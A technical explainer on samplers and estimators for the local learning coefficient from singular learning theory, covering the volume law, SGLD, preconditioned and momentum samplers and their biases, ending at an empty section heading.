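# Alternative samplers and estimators for the local learning coefficient

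## What is estimated, and which parts of the procedure can be replaced

The local learning coefficient (LLC), λ, describes the loss function of a statistical model or neural network around one trained parameter. It measures how fast the volume of near-optimal parameters shrinks as the permitted excess loss goes to zero. The lower the LLC, the more settings of the weights close to the trained one do almost as well. The quantity comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which different parameters can define the same function, as they do in nearly every neural network. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) defined the local version and proposed a way to estimate it in large networks. Researchers now use it mainly to follow training. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) cites several studies in which changes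 in the LLC coincide with qualitative changes in a model's behaviour.

The exact LLC is known for only a few families of models, such as deep linear networks. Almost every published LLC is therefore an estimate, and its accuracy depends on a probability distribution around the trained parameter, an algorithm that draws samples from it, and a formula that turns the samples into λ. A practitioner can replace any of the three, and each introduces its own errors.

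### The volume law

Let L(w) be the population loss, the average loss at parameter w over the distribution that generates the data, and let L_n(w) be the average loss on n data points. Let w* be a local minimum of L. The excess loss is K(w) = L(w) − L(w*), and V(ε) is the volume of the parameters near w* whose excess loss is below ε. As ε goes to zero,

V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ·(−log ε)^(m−1),

where c is a positive constant, λ is a positive rational number and m, the multiplicity, is a whole number of at least 1. Statisticians call λ the real log canonical threshold. When m = 1 the law is a pure power law, and halving a small tolerance ε multiplies the volume by 2^(−λ). Lau and colleagues put this in terms of information: λ is the number of extra bits needed to halve an already small error.

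If the loss is quadratic around w* with positive curvature in all d directions, then λ = d/2 and the curvature affects only the constant c. Neural networks usually have directions with zero curvature. The determinant of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) is then zero, the quadratic approximation no longer determines the volume, and λ can be well below d/2.

The simplest example has one parameter and K(w) = w⁴. The excess loss is below ε exactly when |w| < ε^(1/4), so V(ε) = 2ε^(1/4) and λ = 1/4. A parabola has λ = 1/2, and w⁶ has λ = 1/6. The second derivative at zero is zero for both w⁴ and w⁶, so curvature alone cannot distinguish them.

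In principle, λ and m can be computed exactly for any K. A theorem of Hironaka guarantees a change of variables, piece by piece, after which K is a product of even powers u₁^(2k₁)···u_d^(2k_d) and the volume element has a factor u₁^(h₁)···u_d^(h_d). *Evidence bounds in singular models* (Bhattacharya, Pati and Plummer, 2020) gives an elementary account of the consequences. Within one piece, λ is the smallest of the ratios (h_j + 1)/(2k_j), and m is the number of coordinates that attain it. For w⁴ the only ratio is 1/4. Nobody knows how to carry out the change of variables for a realistic network, so researchers estimate λ by sampling instead.

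### From volumes to an average loss

The sampling methods work with the tempered posterior, the distribution proportional to

prior(w) × exp(−nβL_n(w)).

The inverse temperature β controls how strongly this distribution favours low loss. At β = 1 it is the ordinary Bayesian posterior (for a loss that is a negative log-likelihood), and smaller values spread it over worse parameters. Minus the logarithm of its normalizing constant is the free energy. Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, states the expansion that makes λ important in statistics. At β = 1, with the integral restricted to a neighbourhood of w*, the free energy is

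nL_n(w*) + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + a remainder that stays bounded in probability.

The first term measures fit and the second measures complexity, with λ replacing half the parameter count in the classical Bayesian information criterion. The expansion does not require the loss to be a log-likelihood. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extended it to reinforcement learning, with regret (the shortfall from the best achievable expected reward) as the loss.

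One could rearrange the expansion to estimate λ as the difference between the free energy and nL_n(w*), divided by log n. Lau and colleagues call this the idealized estimator. It requires a normalizing constant in a high-dimensional space, which is hard to compute, so they use an average instead. A short calculation shows why an average suffices, and all the alternatives rely on it too.

Suppose that V(ε) = c·ε^λ, that the prior is flat near w*, and that L_n equals L. The volume of the parameters whose excess loss lies between t and t + dt is then V′(t)dt, which is proportional to t^(λ−1)dt. The tempered posterior multiplies this by e^(−nβt). Under the tempered posterior the excess loss therefore has a density proportional to

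t^(λ−1)·e^(−nβt).

Substituting s = nβt gives a density proportional to s^(λ−1)·e^(−s), so nβK follows a Gamma distribution with shape λ and rate 1. Its mean and variance are both λ. Watanabe's proof makes the same substitution but also accounts for the noise in the data.

Integration by parts confirms this for K = w⁴. It gives 4nβ·E[w⁴] = 1, so the mean of nβK is 1/4 at every temperature. A second integration by parts shows that the variance is also 1/4. With n = 100,000 and β = 1/log n, nβ is about 8,700, the mean excess loss is about 3 × 10⁻⁵, and a typical sample lies about 0.07 from the minimum.

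The mean leads to the usual estimator, which this literature applies at a single temperature:

λ̂ = nβ(E[L_n(w)] − L_n(w*)).

This is the mean-loss estimator. The expected loss it uses, E[nL_n(w)], is the derivative of the free energy with respect to β. After subtracting nβL_n(w*) from the free energy, we can read λ as the slope of the remainder against log β. Another estimator multiplies the posterior variance of the total log-likelihood by β², and Imai (2019) proves in *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds* that it converges to λ.

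*Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) gives formulas for the mean-loss estimator with a factor 1/β where the derivation requires β. Code that uses these formulas as printed would inflate the estimate by a factor of (log n)² at the usual temperature.

### Keeping the sampler near the trained parameter

The volume law concerns a neighbourhood of w*, but a sampler can leave that neighbourhood, and how much this matters depends on what lies nearby. For example, the minima of K = w₁²w₂⁴ fill both coordinate axes. At the point (0, ½), only changing w₁ raises the loss, and it does so quadratically, so λ = 1/2. Away from the other axis, where w₂ = 0, the loss grows as the fourth power of w₂, so λ = 1/4 there. For small ε the region around that second axis has far more volume, and a sampler that starts at (0, ½) and reaches it will eventually return an estimate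 near 1/4. The formal definition of the estimator, as Hitchcock and Hoogland restate it, excludes this case by requiring that w* have the lowest loss in the neighbourhood and that no equally good parameter there have a smaller λ.

Lau and colleagues replace the hard boundary of a neighbourhood with a localizing term, the Gaussian penalty (γ/2)·‖w − w*‖². The sampled density becomes proportional to

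exp(−nβL_n(w) − (γ/2)·‖w − w*‖²).

The penalty is easy to compute, but it changes the distribution over which the mean is taken. In the w⁴ example with n = 100,000, γ = 1 lowers the mean of nβK from 0.250 to 0.249, a negligible change, but γ = 100 lowers it to about 0.18. As γ goes to infinity, the estimate tends to zero for any loss because the samples cannot leave w*. Lau and colleagues recommend values between 1 and 10 when a chain goes wrong. They conjecture, but have not proved, that the penalized free energy has the same λ as the neighbourhood under suitable conditions on γ. Hitchcock and Hoogland acknowledge that a Gaussian penalty falls outside the theorem they rely on. Values of γ also need care when reused from another paper. Furman and Lau, for example, print the penalty without the factor ½, although the update rule in the same paper matches the version with it.

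### The plain SGLD update

Stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) is the standard way to draw the samples. It starts from a continuous random process, the Langevin diffusion, in which a particle drifts towards higher probability while Gaussian noise pushes it about. Under mild conditions its long-run distribution is the target density. SGLD takes finite steps and computes the gradient on a random mini-batch B instead of the full data set:

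w_(t+1) = w_t + (η/2)·[γ(w* − w_t) − nβ∇L_B(w_t)] + √η·ξ_t.

Here η is the step size, L_B is the average loss on the mini-batch, and ξ_t is a vector of independent standard normal numbers, drawn anew at each step. Most papers write ε for the step size, but ε already appears in the volume law.

The full procedure of Lau and colleagues sets β = 1/log n, starts the chain at w*, and records the mini-batch loss at every step. Recording the loss takes no extra computation because it is already computed for the gradient. The procedure then discards an initial burn-in period, averages the remaining losses, subtracts L_n(w*), and multiplies the difference by nβ. In their experiments with deep linear networks, they kept only the last 10% of each chain. Each step takes about as much computation as a step of ordinary training.

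SGLD samples only approximately. The finite step size and the random error in the mini-batch gradient both distort the sampled distribution, and SGLD has no accept-or-reject step to correct either. The step size matters most in practice. The chain starts at the bottom of the basin and its loss has to climb to the equilibrium level, so a step that is too small for the length of the chain gives an estimate that is too low. A step that is too large makes the chain unstable, which makes the estimate too high or causes numerical overflow.

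Hitchcock and Hoogland survey the convergence guarantees for SGLD and find that they assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows far from the minimum. Degenerate losses typically violate this assumption. For example, the loss of a deep linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N in the weights, so its gradient can grow faster than linearly, and full-gradient Langevin steps diverge when it does.

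The w⁴ example shows why the method can still work. The gradient grows as the cube of w, so a step from far enough out overshoots the minimum and lands farther away than it began. With nβ = 8,700 and a step size of 10⁻⁵, this happens beyond |w| ≈ 3.4. The samples lie within a few tenths of zero, so a chain that starts at the minimum has practically no chance of reaching the unstable region. However, this argument covers only one toy loss. Hitchcock and Hoogland treat the good local behaviour of these samplers in networks as an empirical fact that is still unexplained.

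### Where the idealization fails

The Gamma(λ, 1) result assumes a pure power law (m = 1), a training loss equal to the population loss, and no boundary or penalty that cuts off the distribution. None of these assumptions holds exactly, even with a better sampler.

The training loss L_n differs from L by random amounts that depend on which data points were sampled. Watanabe's proof shows that, in the variable s = nβK, this disturbance is of order √(βs). At β = 1 it is as large as the quantity of interest. Lowering β reduces it, which is why β = 1/log n is used, but 1/log n falls very slowly as n grows. When the model can represent the true distribution, Watanabe's expansion of the mean loss in the temperature bounds the leading random error. For λ = 1/2 and a million data points, the standard deviation of this error can be as large as about 0.13. The leading error term vanishes for some losses.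 For others, repeated chains on the same data will give similar estimates that all contain the same error.

The reference value L_n(w*) also introduces an error. In applications, w* is the parameter that training found using the same data, so its loss is slightly lower than the loss at the population minimum. Watanabe shows that n times the difference stays bounded in probability, so after multiplication by β it contributes an error of order 1/log n. Lau and colleagues compared the two reference points in deep linear networks and saw no harm from using the trained parameter.

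A disadvantage of lowering β is that the samples spread farther from the minimum. The mean excess loss under the tempered posterior is λ/(nβ), or λ·log n/n at the usual temperature, and this sets the scale of ε at which the estimator measures the volume law. For a toy problem with λ = 1/2 and n = 10⁶, it is 7 × 10⁻⁶. For a network with λ = 100,000 and the same amount of data, it would be about 1.4, which is hard to describe as the limit ε → 0. Boundaries also begin to matter as the samples spread. For K = w⁴ restricted to |w| ≤ 1, the mean of nβK is still 0.25 at nβ = 8,700, but only 0.14 at nβ = 1.

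### Multiplicity and finite resolution

The logarithm in the volume law causes an error that persists even at very small scales. For example, K = w₁²w₂² on the square [−1, 1]² has the ratio 1/2 in both coordinates, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

The argument of Bhattacharya and colleagues gives the exact volume in a few lines. If w₁ is uniform on [−1, 1], then −log w₁² has an exponential distribution with rate 1/2, and the same holds for w₂. Their sum, −log K, therefore follows a Gamma distribution with shape 2 and rate 1/2. (In general the shape is m and the rate λ when all the ratios are equal. This Gamma distribution describes the logarithm of K under the prior, whereas the Gamma(λ, 1) result describes nβK under the tempered posterior.) The probability that the sum exceeds log(1/ε), multiplied by the area of the square, is

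V(ε) = 4√ε·(1 + ½ log(1/ε)).

Someone who measures this volume and plots log V against log ε will see a line that looks nearly straight. Its slope at ε is

1/2 − 1/(2 + log(1/ε)),

which is about 0.39 at ε = 10⁻³ and 0.44 at ε = 10⁻⁶. To get 0.49 one would have to go down to about 3 × 10⁻⁴³.

Estimators based on the posterior inherit the same problem. For this loss one can compute what each would return with a perfect sampler, a uniform prior on the square and no noise in the data:

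| Quantity (true λ = 0.5) | n = 10⁵ | n = 10⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of nβK at β = 1/log n | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Variance of nβK at β = 1/log n | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Free energy minus nL_n(w*), divided by log n, at β = 1 | 0.34 | 0.36 |

To leading order, the mean is below λ by (m−1)/log(nβ). The free-energy ratio has a larger error, which contains (m−1)·log log n/log n and a constant divided by log n. The mean loss and the free energy thus depend differently on the multiplicity, because the free energy contains a log log n term that the expected single-temperature average lacks. This difference matters to anyone who uses one as a substitute for the other, and a second paper by Imai, *On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (2019), starts from it.

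The bias matters more when λ is small. A shortfall of 0.09 is almost a fifth of a true value of 0.5. In a network with λ in the thousands and a multiplicity of ten, the leading term gives a shortfall of about one unit, far less than the expected error from the sampler. The multiplicity is therefore mostly a concern for small models, which are unfortunately the ones people use to test new estimators against known answers.

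### The choices open to the practitioner

The most conservative change is to keep the mean-loss estimator and draw the samples with a different algorithm. The new algorithm can give each parameter its own step size, add momentum, or restore the accept-or-reject step that SGLD omits. All of these variants estimate the same average under the same tempered posterior, so if their results differ by more than random variation, the difference comes from errors in how they sample that posterior. Changing the sampler does not change the effects of β, γ and the multiplicity.

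A second option is to run the sampler at several temperatures. If the power law holds, the mean loss is a straight line in 1/β with slope λ/n. Estimating λ from the slope does not require L_n(w*), and curvature in the plot suggests that the law does not hold at the resolution in question. Integrating the mean loss over β gives the free energy. Using several temperatures requires more chains, each of which has to reach equilibrium.

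One can also measure V(ε) directly, either by finding how far one can move from w* in random directions before the loss exceeds a threshold, or by working inward through a sequence of decreasing loss levels. This needs no temperature and gives the whole curve of log V against log ε instead of a single average. It is difficult because the volume changes by such large factors. With λ = 1,000, dividing ε by ten divides the volume by 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

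## Giving each parameter its own step size: RMSProp and Adam versions of SGLD

Plain SGLD uses the same step size η for every parameter. The steepest direction of the loss limits how large η can be, so the chain moves slowly along flatter directions. A preconditioner avoids this by giving each parameter its own step size. The mean-loss estimator still applies if the new sampler has the tempered posterior as its long-run distribution, but this condition is easy to violate.

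### The preconditioned Langevin equation

Let π(w) be the density to sample, here the tempered posterior with its localizing term. Let G(w) be a symmetric positive definite matrix, which may vary with position. The preconditioned update is

w_(t+1) = w_t + (η/2)·[G(w_t)∇log π(w_t) + Γ(w_t)] + √η·G(w_t)^(1/2)·ξ_t.

G scales the drift, and the noise has covariance ηG. The correction term Γ has entries Γ_i = Σ_j ∂G_ij/∂w_j. If G is the identity, Γ is zero and the update is plain Langevin dynamics. If G is diagonal, Γ_i is the derivative of parameter i's scaling factor with respect to that parameter.

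Ma, Chen and Fox (2015) prove in *A Complete Recipe for Stochastic Gradient MCMC* that the continuous-time version of this process leaves π unchanged for any such G, because no net probability flows past any point. In coordinate i, the drift carries a flow of ½(G∇log π)_i·π + ½Γ_i·π. Diffusion carries −½Σ_j ∂(G_ij·π)/∂w_j, which the product rule splits into −½Γ_i·π − ½(G∇π)_i. The Γ terms cancel, and the remaining terms cancel because π∇log π = ∇π. If the drift and the noise use different matrices, or Γ is missing, the flows generally don't cancel and the long-run distribution is no longer π.

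Ma and colleagues also prove a converse. Under a mild integrability condition, every continuous Markov process with stationary density π has this form, provided the form includes a second, antisymmetric matrix for momentum-like motion. A proposed sampler that does not fit the form therefore samples from a different distribution. Their continuous equation correctly adds Γ, but several of their discrete update rules place it inside a subtracted bracket, which reverses its sign.

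A mismatch between the drift and noise scaling can change the LLC estimate by a large factor. For example, if two independent parameters have log-posterior curvatures 10⁴ and 1, so that −log π = ½(10⁴w₁² + w₂²) up to a constant, each contributes ½ to the LLC, and λ = 1. If a sampler multiplies the drift of w₁ by 0.01 but leaves its noise unchanged, the variance of w₁ is 100 times too large, and w₁ contributes 50 to the estimate. If the sampler scales only the noise variance by 0.01, w₁ contributes 0.005.

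### How much time a preconditioner saves

Apart from the noise, each step of plain SGLD multiplies w₁ by 1 − 10⁴η/2. The chain is stable only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires η < 4 × 10⁻⁴. At that limit, each step multiplies w₂ by 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁴, so w₂ takes about 5,000 steps to relax.

Even this is optimistic, because a finite step size inflates the variance of w₁ by a factor of 1/(1 − 10⁴η/4), which is infinite at the stability limit. Keeping this inflation to 10% requires η ≈ 3.6 × 10⁻⁵, and the slow direction then takes about 55,000 steps.

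RMSProp, an optimizer for neural networks, divides each parameter's step by the recent root-mean-square size of its gradient. In a direction with log-posterior curvature h, the gradient is −hw and a typical w is 1/√h, so the root-mean-square gradient is √h. In the example, this is 100 for w₁ and 1 for w₂, so the entries of G are 0.01 and 1. The products Gh, which now determine stability and speed, are 100 and 1. The stability limit rises to η = 0.04, and the slow direction relaxes in about 50 steps, or 550 to keep the step-size error within 10%.

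RMSProp thus reduces the spread of curvatures from 10⁴ to 100. A preconditioner equal to the inverse curvature would remove the spread.

### RMSProp-SGLD line by line

Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Preconditioned Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics for Deep Neural Networks*, combined this preconditioner with SGLD. Hitchcock and Hoogland adapted it to the LLC. Let g be the gradient of the average loss on a mini-batch. For each parameter i, every step of their version computes

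v_i ← b·v_i + (1 − b)·g_i²

η_i = η/(√v_i + a)

w_i ← w_i − (η_i/2)·[γ(w_i − w*_i) + nβ·g_i] + √η_i·ξ_i.

The first line keeps a running average of squared gradients over roughly the last 1/(1 − b) steps, where b is the decay rate. The second line turns this average into a step size for the parameter, with a stability constant a that prevents division by zero. Li and colleagues use b = 0.99 (about 100 steps) and a = 10⁻⁵ by default. Hitchcock and Hoogland include neither a nor b in their list of hyperparameters.

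In the third line, η_i multiplies the drift and √η_i multiplies the noise. The localizing term is inside the bracket, so η_i scales it too. If the code applied the penalty with the common step size η instead, the effective penalty on parameter i would be γ(√v_i + a), which almost disappears when gradients are small. The penalty does not enter v, however, so the preconditioner adapts only to the loss.

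Hitchcock and Hoogland start every v_i at 1. If a parameter's typical gradient is 10⁻⁴, v_i has to fall to about 10⁻⁸. With b = 0.99, the initial value dominates the average for about 1,800 steps, and the parameter moves much too slowly during that time. With b = 0.999, this lasts about 18,000 steps. Burn-in has to cover this delay as well as the chain's own relaxation.

Mini-batch noise complicates the square-root rule by making √v depend on the batch size. Suppose the loss is a negative log-likelihood and the model matches the data distribution. Then the covariance of single-example gradients at the minimum equals the Hessian of the loss. In a direction with curvature κ, the noise in a gradient from a mini-batch of size |B| is about √(κ/|B|), while the true gradient at a typical sample is about √(κ/(nβ)). With Hitchcock and Hoogland's settings of a million data points, β = 1/log n and mini-batches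 of 500, the noise is about 12 times larger than the true gradient. Both scale as √κ, so the reduction from 10⁴ to 100 still holds. But using mini-batches four times as large halves √v and doubles every step size, so η has to be tuned again.

Gradient noise also tightens the limit on η. A preconditioner multiplies the variance of the gradient noise by G² but the variance of the injected noise only by G. At the stability limit, with the settings above, the gradient noise in the steepest direction has about 145 times the variance of the injected noise. Reducing it to a tenth of the injected variance requires a step size about 1,450 times smaller. The wait in the example then grows from 50 steps to about 72,000 with the preconditioner, and from 5,000 to about 7 million with plain SGLD. The preconditioner is still about a hundred times faster, but the waiting times calculated for exact gradients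 greatly underestimate the wait with noisy ones. The limit is looser when single-example gradients nearly vanish at the minimum, as they do in a network that fits every example.

Ma and colleagues compensate for gradient noise by subtracting an estimate of its variance from the variance of the injected noise. This works only while the difference remains positive. Hitchcock and Hoogland's version of RMSProp-SGLD does not include this correction.

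### Gradients close to zero

When √v_i is much smaller than a, the step size is about η/a. Lowering a from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁸ can then make the parameter's steps 1,000 times larger, even though the loss function is the same. Networks contain many such parameters. For example, if a ReLU unit outputs zero for every input, the loss does not depend on its outgoing weights, so their gradients are exactly zero.

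Only the localizing term acts on a weight of this kind. Each step multiplies its distance from w* by 1 − ηγ/(2a), so the chain is stable only if η < 4a/γ. With a = 10⁻⁵, the limit is 4 × 10⁻⁵ for γ = 1 and 4 × 10⁻⁷ for γ = 100. Increasing γ to stabilize a chain can therefore destabilize it in the flat directions.

If a is much larger than √v_i for every parameter, the preconditioner is almost constant and the algorithm reduces to plain SGLD with step size η/a. Intermediate cases are common. In the two-parameter example with n = 10⁶ and exact gradients, the root-mean-square gradients of the average loss are about 1.4 × 10⁻³ and 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, so the default a = 10⁻⁵ shortens the steps in the slow direction by about 40%. With mini-batches of 500, the gradients are about 12 times larger and the value of a has little effect. Reproducing an estimate therefore requires knowing the value of a as well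 as the step size.

### What omitting Γ costs

Γ is easy to compute for a diagonal G, but Li and colleagues propose leaving it out to save time. They prove that the omission adds to the mean squared error at most a term of order (1 − b)²/b³, or about 10⁻⁴ at b = 0.99. Hitchcock and Hoogland's version also omits Γ. For anyone who wants to keep it, Li and colleagues' algorithm adds Γ outside the product with G, but their general equation is missing a closing bracket, so G appears to multiply Γ too.

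That bound is less reassuring than it looks. The constant in front of it contains v^(−3/2), which grows without limit as gradients vanish, as they typically do for degenerate losses. The factor 1 − b arises because the proof differentiates only the newest gradient in the running average and treats the older ones as fixed. But if the chain moves little in 100 steps, all the gradients in the average come from nearly the same place, and G depends on the current position much more strongly than the factor indicates.

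The worst case is easy to calculate in one dimension. Without Γ, the long-run density is proportional to π/G instead of π, because the chain lingers where its steps are small. Take K = w^(2k) with exact gradients, a negligible a, and a preconditioner that follows the current gradient, so that 1/G is proportional to |w|^(2k−1). The density becomes proportional to

|w|^(2k−1)·exp(−nβw^(2k)).

Substituting s = nβw^(2k) gives the density e^(−s), whose mean is 1 for every k. So the estimator would return 1 for both w², where λ = 1/2, and w⁴, where λ = 1/4.

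If a is positive, the error disappears in the limit, because 1/G stays above zero at the minimum. Multiplying the density by a function that lies between two positive constants changes volumes by at most a constant factor, which leaves λ unchanged. But at finite n, the error remains wherever typical gradients are larger than a.

Real chains usually behave better than this. When a parameter relaxes in much less time than the moving average covers, v_i and G are almost constant. Mini-batch noise also helps, because its contribution to v_i depends only weakly on position. Deep linear networks are especially favourable because their output is linear in any single weight, so the gradient for a weight depends on that weight only through the prediction error. Where label noise dominates that error, v_i hardly depends on w_i, and Γ_i is close to zero. This may partly explain why RMSProp-SGLD does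 well without the correction in Hitchcock and Hoogland's benchmark, and it would not automatically carry over to other architectures.

Experiments in other papers give mixed evidence on whether Γ can be omitted. Li and colleagues omitted it when they estimated the covariance of a two-dimensional Gaussian with variances 0.16 and 1, and found lower error than plain SGLD over a wide range of step sizes. On a logistic regression with 14 features, the preconditioned sampler again had lower error, measured against a long Hamiltonian Monte Carlo run with an accept-or-reject step. Neither posterior is degenerate, so these tests don't cover the difficult case. Ma and colleagues tried a momentum sampler with a position-dependent preconditioner on two one-dimensional densities, and it converged to the target only with the derivative correction.

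One can avoid the problem by updating v during burn-in and then holding it fixed, which makes G constant and Γ exactly zero. However, the step sizes then no longer shrink if the chain enters a steeper region, so a fixed preconditioner needs a smaller η.

### Adam versions and the effect of smoothing the drift

The optimizer Adam adds a running average of the gradient itself to RMSProp. Two quite different samplers borrow from it. Hitchcock and Hoogland's AdamSGLD computes η_i as above but replaces g in the drift with the average

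m ← b₁·m + (1 − b₁)·g,

and leaves the noise √η_i·ξ_i unchanged. It also divides m and v by 1 − b₁^t and 1 − b₂^t, where b₂ is the decay rate of v. This is Adam's usual correction for averages that start at zero. The pseudocode counts from t = 0, where both divisors are zero, so working code has to start the count at 1.

AdamSGLD smooths the drift but not the noise, so the two no longer match. With Adam's usual b₁ = 0.9, m averages roughly the last ten gradients, so the drift responds late to changes in position, while the noise acts immediately. For a quadratic loss with exact gradients and a constant G, one can solve for the long-run variance, which to first order is too large by a factor of 1 + 4.7ηGh under AdamSGLD and 1 + 0.25ηGh under RMSProp-SGLD. At ηGh = 0.4, a direction that should contribute 0.5 to the LLC contributes 1.46 under AdamSGLD and 0.56 under RMSProp-SGLD.

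The error vanishes as η goes to zero. But smoothing raises the stability limit from ηGh < 4 to ηGh < 76, so an AdamSGLD chain can remain stable at step sizes where its estimate is several times too high. This agrees with Hitchcock and Hoogland's observation that AdamSGLD deteriorates gradually as the step size grows, whereas RMSProp-SGLD fails abruptly.

Hitchcock and Hoogland cite *Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics Algorithms with Adaptive Drifts* (Kim, Song and Liang, 2020) as the source of AdamSGLD, but that paper describes a different algorithm. It keeps the full gradient and the same noise level for every parameter, and adds c·m/√v to the drift. Kim and colleagues call c the bias factor and write it as *a*. A simpler version adds c·m instead.

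In the simpler version, m is close to the current gradient when the step size is small, so the drift is too strong for the noise by a factor of 1 + c. The chain then samples from π^(1+c), which is equivalent to lowering the temperature, and under the power law the mean-loss estimator returns λ/(1 + c). At c = 1, which Kim and colleagues call typical, the estimate is half the true value. Adding c·m/√v also strengthens the drift without adding noise, and the proportional increase is largest where gradients are small.

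Kim and colleagues nevertheless state as a theorem that averages over the chain converge to posterior averages. Their proof relies on an earlier result that requires gradient errors to have mean zero, but they drop that requirement even though the added term is a systematic bias. They did recover the right covariance in a test on a correlated Gaussian, but with c = 0.01 for the simple version and c = 0.1 for the Adam version.

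Their other experiments mostly measure how well a sampler finds good parameters. In a regression whose loss has long narrow ravines, the simple version reached the true parameters in all five runs and the Adam version in four, while SGLD, RMSProp-SGLD and a momentum sampler never did. Finding good parameters is useful for training, but LLC estimation starts at the minimum and needs the correct spread around it, which these samplers do not provide unless c is close to zero.

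### Correlated parameters and richer preconditioners

Kim and colleagues suggest that RMSProp-SGLD failed in the ravines because a diagonal matrix ignores correlations between parameters. The two-curvature example supports this explanation. If we rotate it by 45 degrees, so that the steep and flat directions are the sum and difference of two weights, both weights have the same root-mean-square gradient. RMSProp then gives them equal step sizes, so the flat direction again needs about 5,000 steps.

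A full matrix would solve this but is too large to store. For a 1,000 × 1,000 weight matrix, it would have 10¹² entries. The optimizer Shampoo instead uses a Kronecker-factored preconditioner, which multiplies the gradient matrix by one small matrix on the left and another on the right. For the same layer, these two matrices have 2 million entries in total. *Clarifying Shampoo* (2026) writes the preconditioner as (R ⊗ L)^(−p), where L and R are the left and right factors. The original method used p = 1/4, and many later versions use p = 1/2.

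Turning Shampoo into a sampler would require matching noise, which one can generate as L^(−p/2)·Ξ·R^(−p/2), where Ξ is a matrix of independent standard normal numbers. It would also require either Γ or factors that stay fixed after burn-in. Implementations usually recompute the inverse roots only occasionally, so fixing them would be a small change. Whether a Shampoo sampler would improve LLC estimates is an open question. Hitchcock and Hoogland compared only diagonal preconditioners, and they suggest testing preconditioned momentum samplers and other adaptive schemes in future work.

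Hitchcock and Hoogland used devinterp, a software library for LLC estimation, to run both plain SGLD and RMSProp-SGLD in their language-model experiments. Settings may need to change between implementations, because v can be computed from different gradients. Li and colleagues, like Hitchcock and Hoogland, use the average gradient over the mini-batch, but Kim and colleagues describe the same sampler as using the gradient of the whole log-posterior, including the prior. In LLC estimation that gradient is nβ times larger, about 72,000 times for a million data points at the usual temperature. The same η then gives steps smaller by that factor, and the same a has correspondingly less effect.

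## Adding momentum: mini-batch Hamiltonian and thermostat samplers

A sampler with a momentum variable passes both the gradient and the noise through the same average, so they stay matched, whereas AdamSGLD smooths only the gradient. Hitchcock and Hoogland tested two such samplers, stochastic-gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (SGHMC) and the stochastic-gradient Nosé–Hoover thermostat (SGNHT). Momentum can greatly reduce the time needed to explore slow directions. But it also accumulates the errors in mini-batch gradients, which raises the temperature of the samples and therefore the LLC estimate.

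### Why mini-batch noise heats the system

Let U(w) be minus the logarithm of the density to sample, so that U(w) = nβL_n(w) + (γ/2)‖w − w*‖² up to a constant. Hamiltonian dynamics treats w as the position of a particle on a surface of height U and gives the particle a momentum r:

dw = r dt, dr = −∇U(w) dt.

The total energy U + ½‖r‖² stays constant along the path. The target is the joint density proportional to exp(−U − ½‖r‖²), and discarding r leaves the tempered posterior. Full-batch Hamiltonian Monte Carlo follows this path for a while, accepts or rejects the endpoint, and then draws a new momentum.

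The error in a mini-batch gradient gives the particle a random kick at every step. If one component of the gradient has error variance V and the time step is √η, the kick adds ½ηV to the kinetic energy on average, and nothing in the equations removes this energy. Chen, Fox and Guestrin (2014), in *Stochastic Gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*, prove that the entropy of the particle's distribution then keeps increasing, so the target is no longer stationary. One of their illustrations uses U = ½w², a time step of 0.1 and V = 4. Each step adds about 0.02 to the energy, or about 300 over their 15,000 steps, whereas the mean energy under the target distribution is 1.

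### The balance between friction, noise and temperature

Chen and colleagues add friction to drain the extra energy. With p = √η·r, and U_B for U computed on a mini-batch, the basic SGHMC update is

p_(t+1) = (1 − α)p_t − η∇U_B(w_t) + √(2αη)·ξ_t

w_(t+1) = w_t + p_(t+1).

The friction α lies between 0 and 1, and 1 − α corresponds to the momentum coefficient in ordinary training. At α = 1, the chain keeps no momentum and the update is plain SGLD with step size 2η.

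To see what temperature this samples at, suppose that the update multiplies the gradient by k and injects noise of variance s. Without friction and noise, the motion conserves kU + ½‖p‖² when steps are small. Friction removes a fraction of about 2α of each p_i² per step, and the noise adds s, so they balance when p_i² averages s/(2α). The long-run density is then proportional to exp(−(kU + ½‖p‖²)/(s/2α)), which means that w follows exp(−U/T) with

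T = s/(2αk).

SGHMC has k = η and s = 2αη, so T = 1. Chen and colleagues prove that, in continuous time, the target is the unique stationary distribution when friction and noise match.

Gradient errors add η²V to the noise variance and raise the temperature to 1 + ηV/(2α). To correct for this, Chen and colleagues let the user subtract an estimate of ηV/2 from α when setting the injected noise. Estimating a full covariance matrix takes too much computation for a large network, so they either use a diagonal estimate or set the estimate to zero and rely on a small η.

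### What a temperature error does to the LLC

A sampler at temperature T draws from the tempered posterior with inverse temperature β/T and localizing strength γ/T. Under the power law, the mean excess loss is then Tλ/(nβ). The mean-loss estimator multiplies this by the intended nβ, so it returns Tλ instead of λ. At T = 2, for example, the estimate doubles.

When T is the same in every direction, the samples remain usable, because one can put the true inverse temperature into the estimator. The ordering of different LLCs also survives. Gradient noise is more troublesome because it heats some directions more than others. Take the earlier setting in which the single-example gradients have covariance equal to the Hessian, with n = 10⁶, β = 1/log n and mini-batches of 500. In a direction where U has curvature h, V is about 145h and the temperature is

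T ≈ 1 + 72ηh/α.

Settings that work well for prediction can make the sampling temperature far too high for LLC estimation. For a network trained on 50,000 images of handwritten digits, Chen and colleagues chose η = 2 × 10⁻⁶, α = 0.01 and mini-batches of 500, with no correction for gradient noise. If the same relation between gradients and curvature held for this network, a direction with curvature 0.01 in the average loss would be at about six times the intended temperature. They judged the sampler by test error, which fell faster with SGHMC than with SGLD but does not measure the temperature.

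Software settings can also introduce a temperature error. The SGNHT implementation published by the company Normal Computing has a separate temperature setting, which defaults to 1. Someone who has already multiplied the loss by nβ should leave it at 1, because any other value would apply tempering a second time.

### How much time momentum saves

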